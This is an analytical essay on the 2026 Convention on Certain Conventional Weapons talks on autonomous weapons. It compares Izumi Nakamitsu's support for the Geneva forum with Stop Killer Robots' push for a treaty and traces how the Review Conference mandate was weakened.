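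In practice, Nakamitsu and one of the campaign's founding members were asking governments for the same next step that September, and their difference over scope would have mattered only once negotiations began. The Review Conference did not open negotiations. On 3 December, less than two weeks after it ended, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an argument for revisiting a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

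## Campaigners' pressure for faster talks and a different forum

In 2026 Nakamitsu and Stop Killer Robots both wanted the CCW's Review Conference to open treaty negotiations. The campaign also had a plan for going ahead if a few states refused, but Nakamitsu offered none in public. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, and Russia and the United States got the text weakened so that it no longer contained the word "negotiate". The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding.

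### The 2026 deadline

Campaigners have complained about the pace of the talks since at least 2018, when they thought states could finish a protocol by the end of 2019. In 2022 Stop Killer Robots called the CCW's latest report on autonomous weapons "vacuous". A year later Guterres recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026, which gave the campaign a deadline it could press governments to meet.

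In 2024 Human Rights Watch argued that meeting this deadline would require a new forum. The CCW's calendar supports that argument. In November 2023 the parties instructed the expert group to draft elements of an instrument and report to the Review Conference in November 2026. Unless the parties changed it, that plan left the decision on whether to open negotiations until about six weeks before the deadline. They could have acted sooner, at an annual meeting, but the one in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. By comparison, states negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban through the General Assembly in a few months.

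In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). He also said, correctly, that the deadline was outside the remit of the Geneva talks. The group's mandate does not mention it, so the people drafting the text were never working to it. Nakamitsu did not mention the deadline in her messages of August and September 2026, when it was four months away.

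Some governments were impatient too. At the close of the March session, Belgium's delegate said that AI-driven autonomous systems were already attacking people, and that the forum risked becoming "a debating club" without enough politics. Pakistan's delegate recalled a 2023 session that ran until one or two in the morning, when tired delegates deleted almost everything from the report. Russia's delegate was less concerned, saying it would "really not be a tragedy" if the group ran out of time to make recommendations to the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript.

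Stop Killer Robots made its case for speed in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments published that August. Armies had begun to deploy autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and states now had a draft to negotiate from, so the campaign thought one year of negotiations would be enough. It also argued that more discussion in search of wider consensus was pointless, because states should settle their remaining differences in the negotiations.

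This last argument is weaker if the negotiations take place in the CCW, where a state that does not want a treaty can delay negotiations as easily as discussions.

### Nakamitsu's case for the CCW

Nakamitsu made her fullest recent case for the CCW in her September message to the committee preparing the Review Conference. She called the convention "uniquely important", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). She said it had brought states together for more than four decades to address the humanitarian consequences of certain weapons and to strengthen the application of humanitarian law to new ones. Its strength, she said, had "always rested on the willingness of states to engage constructively", bridge their differences and look for solutions.

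Nakamitsu is right that the CCW brings states together, but its record on new weapons is less impressive. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Her remark about compromise is partly a warning, because if the CCW is only as strong as its members' willingness to bridge differences, it can do little when one of them is unwilling.

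Her praise is weak evidence that she preferred the CCW to the General Assembly. She was addressing a meeting of CCW parties, and a UN official would be unlikely to tell them that the talks belonged in another forum. She does not appear to have argued against the General Assembly route, and her deputy opened the Assembly's consultations on her behalf in 2025.

Her messages to the expert group had a narrower purpose. She sent the first on 2 March 2026, which UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026) records in one sentence without quoting it. In the second, on 31 August, she added to her warning about the narrowing window, saying that technology must not outpace the protections of humanitarian law. She asked the group only to reach consensus on elements of an instrument, which is as far as its mandate goes, through "cooperation, flexibility, and compromise".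 According to the United Nations transcript, she said this would give states a foundation for future decisions and show the enduring value of multilateralism.

Nakamitsu and the campaign wanted different things from that week. The campaign's August briefing asked states to make sure the draft was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". Nakamitsu asked them to compromise, and compromising with states that want fewer rules usually means removing some rules.

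The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to in den Bosch's statement to the preparatory committee (transcript in United Nations, 2026). The committee's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, praised the group for agreeing on a set of elements. Løvold called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. Nakamitsu got the consensus she had asked for, but the report was apparently weakened to reach it, which the campaign had warned against.

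### The campaign's fallback

Despite its complaints about the CCW, the campaign asked for a negotiating mandate there first. It had some reason to think one was possible. By its count, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument, and more than 70, including 66 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But the campaign had also pointed to the convention's longstanding difficulty reaching consensus on bold action, and in its August briefing it explained what states could do if consensus failed again.

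The fallback was Article 8 of the convention, which provides another way to start negotiating a protocol:

1. A party, or a group of parties, sends a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who is the convention's depositary, the official responsible for its formal paperwork.
2. The Secretary-General writes to all 128 parties and asks for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, which means at least 65, there is a negotiating conference. Any state may attend, including those outside the CCW.

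The process is attractive because no single state can stop it at any of these steps. If Russia objected in writing, its objection would count as one vote out of 128.

By the campaign's own figures, there were 66 supporting parties, one more than the 65 needed. But the 66 had only said they would negotiate from a particular text, and some might be reluctant to outvote the United States and Russia in a forum that normally works by consensus. The briefing does not explain how the conference would make decisions. If it kept the consensus rule, Russia could attend and block the protocol there instead.

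The campaign was prepared to leave the CCW if necessary. It told states that the exact route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that if some refused to take part, "those that still value international law" should go ahead without them. The campaign was less insistent about the forum than Human Rights Watch had been in 2024, but no less insistent about timing.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

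Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were in circulation by late October. Seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

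The campaign insisted on a one-year mandate. According to Løvold, it said a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Support was almost unchanged from 2023, when 164 states backed a much milder resolution.

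The majority in the vote was large enough that it could have opened negotiations under the Assembly itself, but it asked the CCW to do so, less than three weeks before the Review Conference. Many governments probably still preferred a process that included the big military powers, or were willing to give the Geneva talks one last chance. Belgium had warned that month that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

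Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, but support for a treaty was broad. A clear majority initially backed Schialer's proposal, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. By the middle of the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these 98 states a little more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

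The text then got weaker at almost every stage. Much of the drafting took place behind closed doors, and the fullest account of it is by Løvold, who openly favours a treaty:

| Time | What the text would have had states do | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | This was Schialer's proposal |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" | All the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording |
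| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mostly restate existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Agree on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol" had gone |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The question of legal force was left for later |
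| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had both gone |

The "framework protocol" seems to have puzzled everyone, because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. By Friday night the majority was dropping its own demands to keep Russia and the United States on board. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If so, redrafting could not have won Russia's consent to the word "negotiate" that night. This part of the account comes from delegates' conversations in the corridors, and some of them suspected that the missing instructions were a tactic.

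The United States and Russia gave different reasons for their opposition. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against states' defence interests. Most of the other governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. A longer drafting session would not have settled the disagreement, because it is about whether new law is needed.

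Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will have to decide that by consensus too.

Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. That description has some merit, because the old mandate covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" and the group may now draft the instrument itself. But it is still undecided what legal force the instrument will have and whether it will prohibit anything.

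Supporters of a treaty could also have blocked this mandate, since the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. By the standard the campaign set in October, they should have, because it specifies no outcome. They presumably accepted it because the expert group's old mandate had expired, and without a new one the CCW would have had no talks on autonomous weapons.

### Reactions to the outcome

Speaking for the campaign, Van Rooijen said that armies were already deploying the technology and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". According to JURIST, the campaign also complained that the diluted mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously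 exposed". The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Others questioned the forum. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed the CCW's consensus principle for an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the result cast doubt on whether the current negotiating framework was viable. Løvold, who quotes both, concluded that states serious about the problem would now have to pursue rules elsewhere.

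Campaigners directed this pressure mainly at governments and the CCW's way of working, and very little of it at UN staff. In its August briefing, the campaign addressed its recommendations to states, and the only task it gave the Secretary-General was to pass on a proposal under Article 8. Neither that briefing nor the accounts by Løvold and JURIST criticise Nakamitsu or UNODA by name. The simplest explanation is that she had no vote and had publicly asked for the same decision as the campaigners.

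Nakamitsu does not appear to have commented publicly on the conference, either during it or since. Guterres sent it an appeal, but that does not show what she thought of the result. It is therefore unknown whether she still thinks the CCW can produce a treaty, or whether she would support states that tried to negotiate one elsewhere.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The conference was a fair test of the CCW, since the supporters had a draft text, a large majority and the UN's public backing. It went much as the campaign had feared. Nearly all the willingness to bridge differences that Nakamitsu described came from the states that wanted a treaty, and they got very little in return. Nobody tried another forum, so it is unclear whether one would have met the 2026 deadline.

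The usual reply to the campaign is that a treaty negotiated in another forum would probably not bind Russia or the United States. This is a serious objection, because a ban does little to protect soldiers or civilians from an army that has not accepted it. States that join may also come to regret it. Al-Monitor noted that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, because of the threat from Russia. A government with a hostile neighbour might likewise hesitate to give up autonomous weapons that the neighbour is free to use.

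But a CCW protocol would not automatically bind Russia or the United States either, since each party decides separately whether to accept it. The CCW makes them more likely to accept the rules, because they help write them, but it also lets them veto any rule they dislike. Accepting that veto may make sense when the powers want some kind of agreement, as they did on blinding lasers in 1995, but it makes little sense when one of them will not even agree to negotiate, as in November 2026.

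A treaty made outside the CCW could still include countries that have something to give up. Some of the states behind a paper that Brazil tabled in the CCW have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. And if Nakamitsu is right that the landmine treaty has stigmatised mines worldwide, a treaty on autonomous weapons could have some effect on countries that never sign it, although it is harder to stigmatise a weapon when the forbidden part is software that outsiders cannot see.

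To break the deadlock, a government would have to either send the Article 8 proposal or introduce a resolution in New York that opens negotiations there. The new mandate may make this harder, because a government nervous about outvoting Russia and the United States can now argue that the expert group should be allowed to finish its work in 2028.
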